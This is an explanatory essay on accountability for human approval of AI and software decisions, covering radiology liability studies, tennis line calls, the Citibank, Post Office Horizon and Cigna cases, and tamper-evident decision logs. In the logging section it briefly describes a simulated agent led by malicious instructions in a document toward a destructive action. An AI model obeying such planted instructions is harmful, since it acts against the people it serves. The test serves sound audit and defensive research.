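Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told how often its negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it isn't. A firm that wants its approvers to overrule software when they should could therefore publish the software's error rate.

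These results measure only the blame for missing something. A radiologist who follows a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan, but this seldom ends in court, so F is small and V is large. If V were nine times F, the radiologist would order the scan even when the flag had an 85% chance of being false. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If a radiologist wrongly disagrees with AI, Baird says, "this will be used against you", and patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

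Hindsight makes the blame worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse the person who missed an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and they can see it. The same is true of entry 48213, since anyone who already knows about the mistake will immediately notice the twelve-month term on the invoice.

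A good record may also increase the fear of blame. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them. The paper also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Disagreeing with AI does not always look worse, however. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors might have made the same decision.

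In all three groups, a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose got better ratings than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the advice. So the study found no general penalty for overruling AI.

But a doctor who rejects the standard dose gives an unusual one, and participants may have objected to the dose instead of the disagreement. The effect of agreeing with the AI is clearer if the dose stays the same, as in these average ratings from the American group:

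| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor gained 0.42 points when the AI agreed with the dose, whether it was standard or unusual. This protection is modest, though larger than the 0.29 points gained by giving the standard dose. In the German physicians' ratings, the AI's agreement made a significant difference only for the unusual dose, where it added about three-quarters of a point. Their ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

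### A second look for the jury

Doctors can also reduce their exposure by changing how they work. In a 2026 experiment in *Nature Health*, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors another version of the brain-bleed case. In one story, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again after seeing the flag. In both, the radiologist missed the bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

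*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) decided the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when there was a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when there were two.

The second reading did not help the patient in the story, but it protected the radiologist by making them look more careful. Bernstein told the medical journal AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something.

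Two readings might also catch more bleeds, though the experiment did not test this. In the experiments modelled on Catalonia's prison software, wrong advice did the most harm when people saw it before making their own judgement, so reading the scan first without AI may help. The jurors considered only a case in which the AI was right. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the benefit of a double reading is unknown when the AI also misses the problem.

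### Overriding to look competent

Fear of a lawsuit makes people more likely to agree with the machine, but concern for their reputation can make them less likely to. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to sort images into categories. The workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator would later help decide which workers to invite back at double the pay.

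The evaluator would see how accurate each worker had been, but some workers knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest, and they were less accurate, at 76.4% against 79.1%.

They tried a little harder, spending about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also turned down more good advice and were no better at choosing when to switch.

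This happened even though all the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same job, with the same AI. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew of their strong record made no difference. When Almog let workers choose a quality to highlight in their public feedback, those whose feedback would also reveal their use of AI were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

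Their fears were justified. Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, and gave them a financial incentive to favour accurate partners. On average, they penalised a worker slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

Concern about image can also change how people use AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave a similar task to 220 people, all of whom had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had earned a bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with the average. The comparison could not affect their pay, but their use of the AI was 4.5 percentage points lower than the other half's, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

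These results complicate the British regulator's advice about reviewers who routinely agree with the software. If Calder reported Brandt's override rate to the board, Brandt could improve it by rejecting a few good entries each week. The share of her overrides that prove right is a safer figure to report, because rejecting good entries would lower it.

### Extra signatures, paperwork and delay

A person makes a defensive decision when they choose an option they know is worse for the organisation because it protects them if something goes wrong. Brandt can do this without approving or rejecting the entry, by asking for a second signature, sending it to the tax department or waiting for more information.

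The model can include this third choice. Suppose Brandt expects 10 units of blame for either kind of mistake, and 1 unit for referring the entry to a colleague who will settle it. She then refers every entry she thinks has a 10% to 90% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs Calder 10 units and the colleague's time costs it 3, the firm would want her to refer only those between 30% and 70%. Brandt refers too many entries because most of the cost of a referral falls on somebody else.

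Requiring a second signature may also make the first approver less careful. If two approvers expect to split any blame equally, each has the same threshold for approval as a sole approver, but half as much reason to open the invoice. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a second person did not significantly change the number of mistakes.

The best evidence of how common such behaviour is comes from medicine. In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, most often by ordering extra tests or referring patients to other specialists. Some may have exaggerated, because the survey took place during a dispute over insurance costs. The behaviour they reported is still the kind that Baird expects from radiologists who use AI.

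Defensive paperwork is harder to recognise because it resembles good record-keeping. Brandt helps the next person who looks at an entry if she notes that the invoice covers twelve months, but she helps only herself if she attaches the same statement to all 10,000 entries saying that she relied on the software in good faith. Delay is equally easy to disguise, because an entry that waits in a queue until the end of the month does not count as an error.

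Fear can also lead people to hide mistakes. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. This was probably because their nurses were more willing to report errors. Edmondson found that staff in other teams feared punishment for doing so. If Brandt found the mistake in entry 48213 herself, she might be tempted to correct it quietly as a routine adjustment, and nobody would learn that the software mishandles annual contracts. For this reason, some industries review incidents without assigning blame.

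### Tennis umpires under review

Tennis is a good test of whether blame makes people more careful, because cameras can establish whether each call was right. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If Hawk-Eye contradicts the officials, the stadium screen shows everyone their mistake. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) studied 109 matches from before players could challenge calls and 589 from afterwards, all recorded by Hawk-Eye.

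The threat of correction changed which mistakes officials made. For balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, the share of "out" balls wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while the share of "in" balls wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

A wrong "out" call causes more trouble than a wrong "in" call. If officials wrongly call a ball "in" during a rally, the correction settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Challenges overturned a larger share of wrong "in" calls (34%) than of wrong "out" calls (22%), so officials can't have been trying merely to avoid corrections, and seem instead to have been avoiding the more embarrassing corrections that follow wrong "out" calls.

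The officials' behaviour within matches supports this explanation. After a public reversal, their next close calls shifted away from the mistake they had just made, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call. In American baseball, players gained the right to challenge ball and strike calls in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) found that umpires' calls there also shifted within a game after a public overturn.

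The comparison between the two periods is less certain, because tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they observed both with and without the system, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Whether the shift is good for tennis depends on how much harm each mistake does. If both are equally harmful, the officials' response makes the system about 32% more valuable than if they had kept calling balls as before. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, their response makes the system less valuable. The officials were responding to their own embarrassment, which may not match the harm to the sport.

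Knowing that a machine would catch their errors did not make officials careless. Their error rate on shots landing within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, although this could easily be chance. Errors on shots other than serves fell by 2.3 points, or about 17%, which is the best evidence that officials took more care, but this result is significant only at the looser 10% level.

Officials' overall error rate on serves did not change. They made fewer mistakes on serves that landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line, but their error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, so officials may have improved mainly where they had time to look more carefully.

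Accountability for defaults helped the Chinese loan officers, perhaps also because they had half an hour with each applicant. Almog's freelancers looked longer at blurred images but learned nothing more from them.

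## What happens when an approved decision proves wrong?

Once Calder has traced its repairs overspend to entry 48213, it will learn more if it leaves the question of fault until last, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know. Reprimanding Brandt and posting the correction would be quicker, but the firm would then never learn why the software assigned the bill to the wrong account, or how many other bills it has handled the same way.

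### The order of an investigation

Calder should first stop any automatic deletion of records, copy the invoice, the draft entry, the approval log and the software's settings, and ask the vendor to keep the version of the model that drafted the entry. Vendors replace models often, and a newer version may not repeat the mistake. Somebody other than Brandt or the software's administrator should hold the copies, since either might have a reason to change the originals.

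Investigators next need to reconstruct what Brandt saw, which may be less than the database contains. They need the screen layout in use that day, any warnings it displayed, how many entries were in the queue and how long she spent on this one. They can then show the same screen to several other accountants, mixing the entry with correct ones so that nobody knows which is wrong. If most of them approve it too, carelessness is a poor explanation. Safety specialists call this a substitution test, and it guards against hindsight, which makes missed errors look obvious.

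Then Calder has to find the other decisions that went wrong for the same reason. Waiting for complaints would reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If the software mishandles annual contracts, the firm should list every bill since the last update that covers more than one month, including those too small to upset a budget. It should also check a random sample of the bills that the search left out, in case its description of the fault is too narrow. If it checks 300 and all are correct, Calder can be about 95% confident that the same fault affects fewer than 1% of the bills left out.

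Calder can then reverse each wrong entry. But some corrections can't wait for the earlier steps. A bank that has sent money to the wrong place must ask for it back within hours, and an insurer that has wrongly refused urgent treatment must reconsider the claim that day.

Calder must also tell its auditors and the people who relied on the mistake, such as the manager who received the cost report on 28 March. An insurer would have to write to patients who never appealed, who are the least likely to know that anything went wrong.

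Only then does it make sense to decide who was responsible.

### Four causes that look alike in a log

The remedy for a wrong approval depends on its cause, which can be bad input, faulty software, a screen or workload that made the error hard to catch, or a careless or dishonest approver.

| Cause | What a full record would show about the maintenance bill | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input | The supplier's invoice gave the wrong service dates and the software read them correctly | Obtain a corrected invoice and compare future ones with the contract |
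| Faulty software | The invoice was right, and the same version makes the same mistake again | Repair or withdraw that version and correct its other errors |
| Misleading screen or impossible workload | The screen left out the dates and Brandt had no time to open the invoice; other accountants miss the error too | Redesign the screen or shorten the queue |
| Careless approver | The dates were on the screen, Brandt had time to read them, and other accountants catch the error | Train, discipline or replace the approver |
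| Dishonest approver | Brandt gained from the entry, or treated one supplier's bills differently from the rest | Remove her access and call in fraud investigators |

The error in entry 48213 had two of these causes. The software picked the wrong account, and Brandt had about a minute to notice. Fixing only the software would leave her just as likely to miss its next mistake.

A single rerun can miss a software fault, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. If it picks the wrong account 30 times in 100, one rerun has a 70% chance of picking the right one. Investigators should run the same input many times and count the failures.

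An ordinary approval log looks the same whatever caused the wrong decision, so a firm that relies only on the log can easily turn the approver into what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### Citibank's $894 million payment

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent about $894 million, most of it the bank's own money. This happened because the wires also included what the law firm Choate (2022) describes as the full principal of the loan, which was not due until 2023.

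Three people had approved the payment, under a procedure bankers call "six eyes". A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave the final approval.

The mistake came from an awkward feature of the bank's loan software, Flexcube. Revlon was rearranging its debts with some of the lenders, and the easiest way to pay the interest was to record in Flexcube that Revlon was repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, the screen showed that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal ledger account. All three people thought this was enough, but the manual said the user also had to fill in two other boxes, labelled "FRONT" and "FUND".

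Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. It looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

Three approvals offered little more protection than one because the approvers shared a misunderstanding. Suppose each of them would miss 40% of errors, as Brandt does in the earlier example. All three together would miss only 6.4% if their mistakes were independent, but still 40% if they all missed the same errors. A program that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have caught this error, and that check requires no knowledge of Flexcube.

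The manager could have stopped the payment but probably could not have redesigned the software. The approvers could have consulted the manual, so the screen was not the only cause. Citibank controlled the record, which included emails and screenshots as well as the approvals, and used it in court to show that the payment was a genuine mistake. This would have been harder to show if the record had contained only the three approvers' names and the times they approved.

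Staff noticed the mistake the next day and asked the lenders to return the payment. According to Choate, lenders who had received about $385 million agreed, but investment managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million.

In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for those managers after a trial. Under New York's "discharge-for-value" rule, a creditor who receives money by mistake can keep it if it pays a genuine debt and the creditor did not know about the mistake. The payments matched what Revlon owed to the cent, and it seemed hard to believe that a bank like Citibank would send so much money by accident. Furman accepted that the lenders had believed Revlon was repaying them early.

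In *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, vacated this judgment. JD Supra, a legal news service, explains that a creditor needed a "present entitlement" to the money to rely on the rule, and these lenders had none because the loan was not yet due. The court also held that the lenders had reason to ask questions, because Revlon was short of cash and had not given the notice that normally precedes early repayment. Letting them keep the money would have given them a "huge windfall".

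Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022. By then, Citibank rather than the approvers had borne the risk of losing over $500 million for more than two years. That risk had grown in June 2022, when Revlon filed for bankruptcy and became unlikely to repay the bank.

### The Post Office and Horizon

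Citibank could at least afford to pay for its own mistake, whereas the British Post Office spent years collecting money from people who had made no mistakes.

Subpostmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu developed and ran. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, subpostmasters counted the cash and stock in their branches and compared them with Horizon's figures. They had to accept the account to carry on trading. If Horizon showed a shortfall, they could pay it themselves or "settle centrally", which left the Post Office to pursue them for the money. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so anyone who disagreed had to telephone a helpline.

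The subpostmaster was therefore the named person, but had little power over the accounts that carried their name. They could recount the cash, but could not look inside Horizon to see why its figure was higher. Brandt, by contrast, can open an invoice and find the service dates.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (July 2025) found that bugs in Horizon had created losses that were "illusory rather than real", and that some Fujitsu employees knew before the system reached branches that this could happen. Many Post Office employees also knew or should have known, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and 2013 it used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Across the UK, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands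 liable for money that had never gone missing.

In 2019 the Post Office argued in court that subpostmasters were a safeguard against errors in Horizon. Its expert witness listed 18 "countermeasures" that he thought made the system robust, including subpostmasters watching their own accounts. Counsel put it to him that, by this logic, the lawsuit against the Post Office was also a countermeasure. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court's ruling on the system, rejected the argument that subpostmasters were a safeguard. A subpostmaster might notice a payment that appeared twice, but that depended on the type of bug, the amount and the person's memory. Subpostmasters were also more likely to notice a problem they already knew about, but neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office generally told them about known bugs.

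The Post Office had long denied that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. The litigation established that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that in the older version of Horizon they could make an insertion look as though it came from the branch. Fraser found that a whole team of support staff had very wide access. This undermined the argument that a transaction under a subpostmaster's login must be the subpostmaster's own work, though it does not mean that remote changes caused most of the shortfalls, which could also come from bugs.

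Fujitsu kept fuller audit data on branch transactions. The Post Office had to request extracts, and under their contract Fujitsu charged for requests above a yearly allowance. Subpostmasters could not obtain the data directly, although it might have cleared them.

In October 2012, Horizon's records seemed to show that the subpostmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, had reversed a customer's payment of a £76.09 phone bill. The subpostmaster denied it, and Fujitsu's underlying data showed that the system had reversed the payment itself while recovering from a lost connection. A Post Office analyst warned in 2013 that the reports investigators normally used did not make system-generated reversals clear. In the table's terms, faulty records had made a software problem look like a dishonest approver.

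Attempts to correct the accounts also went wrong. When Horizon and a client such as a bank disagreed about a transaction, Post Office staff could send the branch a "transaction correction", which changed what the subpostmaster owed. Fraser considered figures for corrections that subpostmasters had disputed, all involving transactions with the bank Santander. About 77% of these corrections stood, so the Post Office should not have issued the other 23%. The Post Office's expert thought this showed the process worked well, while Fraser expected accuracy of well over 90%. These percentages don't give the error rate for all corrections, because subpostmasters presumably disputed the more doubtful ones and may have paid others without checking. The Post Office did not keep the data needed to work out the overall rate.

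Correcting the results has taken far longer than producing them. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single Act, instead of leaving each person to appeal. The inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and expected more. Railton, the Post Office's chair, put payments so far at over £1.2 billion, to 9,100 people, in *We apologise unreservedly*, a statement on the response to the inquiry's report. Taxpayers fund most of this because the government owns the Post Office, but the loss first fell on the people it pursued, some of whom were bankrupted or imprisoned.

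Investigators are also still looking for other affected decisions. The 2024 Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and that its reviews of those cases were moving slowly.

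The final part of the inquiry's report, which should say more about who was responsible, had not appeared by the end of November 2026, partly because the inquiry must let people respond to its criticisms before it publishes them. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported in June that this might continue into the autumn. Police have interviewed 12 of their 15 main suspects under caution and hope to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. They have eight million documents to work with, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Horizon linked a shortfall to a subpostmaster on the day it appeared, but identifying anyone else has taken more than 25 years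 and is still unfinished.

### Cigna's batch denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna approved automated claim denials, but the company had designed the work so that they had almost nothing to review. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system in 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Software called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a Cigna doctor who reviewed claims. The medical director signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

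Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The last point is partly fair, because these patients had already had their tests, but they could still receive a bill. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and former doctors said that the totals in its internal spreadsheet were all denials.

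One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test in autumn 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The refusal letter carried the name of a medical director who, according to the spreadsheet, denied about 60,000 claims in a month. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

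The medical director could in principle have refused to sign, but former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, so they had no basis for refusing, and a monthly scorecard tracked how many cases they cleared. Cigna controlled that record, and the patient saw only the doctor's name. The spreadsheet was much better evidence than the name of how much review a signature represented, but it became public only because reporters obtained it.

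The savings depended on the lack of review. Former executives said a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper. Signing in batches removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Spending five minutes reviewing each file would have reduced that saving, and a full review could have eliminated it.

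Appeals corrected only some of the mistakes. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined. Appeals are even rarer in some other parts of the market. Rogin reported for PBS that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2%.

When a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in 2023, the committee's chair pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment. Cigna overturned about 80% of the refusals they appealed, ProPublica reported. That rate is a good reason to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. It does not mean that 80% of PXDX denials were wrong, because those involved different plans and a different kind of decision, and people with strong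 cases may be more likely to appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports their allegation that the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to continue, without deciding whether the reviews had broken the law.

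### Reporting mistakes without punishment

All three organisations learned about their mistakes late or from somebody with a reason to complain. The aviation industry has tried to find mistakes earlier by making it safe for people to report their own errors.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

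The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years.

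Protection of this kind seems to make people report more. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 in a year to more than 900. Greater carelessness can't explain so large a rise, so most of those incidents must previously have gone unreported. Edmondson similarly found that better-led hospital nursing teams recorded more errors.

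It is harder to tell whether the reports prevent accidents. NASA has collected more than two million, and its staff send out alerts about hazards such as confusing charts. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also acquired better aircraft, better training and equipment that warns pilots of high ground, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens. They are most useful for discovering that a problem exists, which is what Calder needs if its software mishandles a kind of bill no one has thought to check.

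The usual objection to blame-free review is that it lets culpable people escape consequences. Exclusions in aviation's rules are meant to prevent this by denying blame-free protection for crimes and deliberate violations, and European law also denies it for gross negligence. But these exclusions work only if someone is willing to suspect a colleague.

In September 2026 a public inquiry reported on the English hospital where Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering seven babies, had worked. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a law firm's summary, describes a collective inability to contemplate deliberate harm and says the hospital had no procedure for handling such a suspicion. Senior doctors who raised concerns faced recrimination. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* adds that staff did not record sudden deteriorations. It also reports the inquiry's conclusion that outside reviews cannot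 replace a referral to the police when someone suspects deliberate harm.

The hospital is an imperfect test of blame-free reporting, because the people who suffered were those who spoke up. It still shows the danger of handling possible dishonesty through a process designed for honest mistakes. Calder could send anything that suggests theft, such as an approver's hidden link to a supplier, straight to fraud investigators.

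Confidentiality can also keep information from the people harmed by a mistake. At the hospital, parents learned from the press that deaths had risen. But a firm can disclose an error and still protect the person who reported it. If Brandt tells Calder that she approved a batch of annual contracts without opening the invoices, the firm could waive any penalty, leave her name in the approval log and give its auditors a list of every wrong entry.

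## How is a tamper-resistant decision record built?

An investigator can work out why entry 48213 went wrong only if Calder recorded the right facts at the time and nobody has changed them since. A record is tamper-evident if people can detect a later change, and tamper-resistant if the change is also difficult to make. Most techniques that firms use make records tamper-evident, and they cost little.

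### The contents of one record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for software agents. For each action, the system stores what the model proposed, which rules the proposal was checked against, who approved it and what they saw, what ran and what changed as a result. It also stores the information the agent used, the versions of its code and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task.

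Calder needs nearly all of this for a ledger entry. Its record of entry 48213 might look like this, with long fingerprints shortened:

| Field | Entry 48213 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Supplier's invoice, fingerprint 7c1e…a904, received 4 March, 09:12 |
| Software and policy | Posting model 4.2, prompt template 17, account rules version 31 |
| Proposal | Debit repairs and maintenance $12,000, credit accounts payable $12,000; confidence 97% |
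| What the approver saw | Summary screen, layout 6, with supplier, amount and accounts; no service dates and no warnings; invoice not opened |
| Identity and authority | Helen Brandt, controller, signed in with a password; may approve entries up to $50,000 |
| Decision | Approved, meaning "summary checked" |
| Time | Displayed 5 March, 10:14:07; approved 10:14:38 |
| Change and reason | None |
| Effect | Posted as 48213 at 10:14:39; both balances rose by $12,000 |
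| Links | Fingerprint of the previous record, and of this one |

The proposal and the effect need separate fields because they can differ. If the record held only the final entry, nobody could tell whether Brandt had approved the amount that posted. The correction gets its own record, which refers to entry 48213.

Ordinary logs usually omit what the approver saw. Calder can store the screen layout's version and the data shown, then redraw the screen months later for the accountants in a substitution test.

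Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and some vendors' contracts may prohibit customers from logging it.

Software can fill in every field except the reason for a change. If Brandt spent ten seconds typing a reason for each of her 10,000 monthly decisions, it would take nearly 28 hours. Typing reasons only for the 258 entries she rejects in the earlier example, where 1% of entries are wrong, would take 43 minutes.

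Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an agent that had read a document containing malicious instructions, then searched its log for the safety rule that had checked a destructive action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct match. The researchers designed both the failure and the searches, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation.

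### Fingerprints and chains

The fingerprints in the table come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single digit on the invoice gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If someone swaps the invoice in Calder's document store, the new file's hash will not match the one in the decision record.

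The software has to write a given record exactly the same way each time, because "12000" and "12000.0" mean the same amount but have different hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore use a format with fixed rules for numbers and the order of fields.

If an administrator can edit both the invoice and the decision record, a hash does not protect Calder, because the administrator can replace the invoice and its hash. A hash chain makes this harder because each record includes the hash of the record before it, so its own hash depends on every earlier record in the log.

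In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's amount, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Entry 48213 has an amount of 12,000 and the fingerprint before it is 409, so the sum is 7 × 409 + 12,000 = 14,863 and the new fingerprint is 905.

| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | Recalculated fingerprint |
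|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48212 | $3,400 | 409 | $3,400 | 409 |
| 48213 | $12,000 | 905 | $21,000 | 932 |
| 48214 | $850 | 206 | $850 | 395 |

Suppose an administrator changes the second amount to $21,000 and leaves the rest of the log alone. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 932, but the record contains 905. If the administrator also changes the recorded fingerprint to 932, entry 48214 still lists 905 as the previous fingerprint.

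But an administrator who controls the whole log can also recalculate every later fingerprint. The new chain of 409, 932 and 395 is consistent and contains no evidence of the original. Rebuilding a month of 10,000 entries would take about half a second at the speed of Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype.

A checkpoint reveals this kind of change. If Calder sent the latest fingerprint, 206, to its outside auditors before the change, they will see that it does not match 395 and know that somebody has altered the log. They would need an earlier copy to find out which entry was altered. A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so an administrator could still rewrite anything added since the last one.

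(The toy rule would fool nobody for long, because changing the amount to $12,997 also gives 905. SHA-256 exists to make such coincidences practically impossible to find.)

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a real hash chain by editing and deleting records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine of those positions. It missed changes to the final record because there was no later record to check it against. The simulated attacker evidently did not recalculate the later hashes. If it had, a chain with no outside checkpoint would have revealed none of the changes.

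### Signatures, timestamps and locked storage

A chain shows that records have changed but not who wrote them. A digital signature shows who signed a record by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed a particular file and that the file has not changed since.

An administrator could now write an approval in Brandt's name into the log. If Brandt signed the hash of each exact proposal with a key on a small device she carries, an administrator could not invent an approval or move a real one to another entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend something similar for systems in real use, since a name typed into a log proves very little. Someone who stole Brandt's device and learned her PIN could still sign as her.

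The auditors must obtain Brandt's public key separately from the log. Otherwise a forger could sign a false record with a new key and attach the matching public key, and the signature would appear valid. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a logging system that never accepts a key just because it is stored beside the signature.

Signatures do not stop Calder from backdating a record, because an administrator can set the server's clock back. To prevent this, Calder sends the record's hash to a timestamping authority, an outside service with its own clock. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns them without seeing the record itself. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time but not when it was created, so Calder should request one soon after each decision.

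Write-once storage makes a record tamper-resistant by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. It is the older of the two options that the SEC gives broker-dealers. Some cloud services offer a weaker version that lets a senior enough administrator lift the lock. Even the strict version does not stop someone from falsifying an entry before the system stores it.

### Merkle trees

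To check one old record against a chain's latest checkpoint, an auditor needs the hashes of every record added since. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, lets the auditor check the record with far fewer hashes.

Given four records, A, B, C and D, Calder hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD. Hashing those two together gives a single value called the root, which is the checkpoint that Calder sends out.

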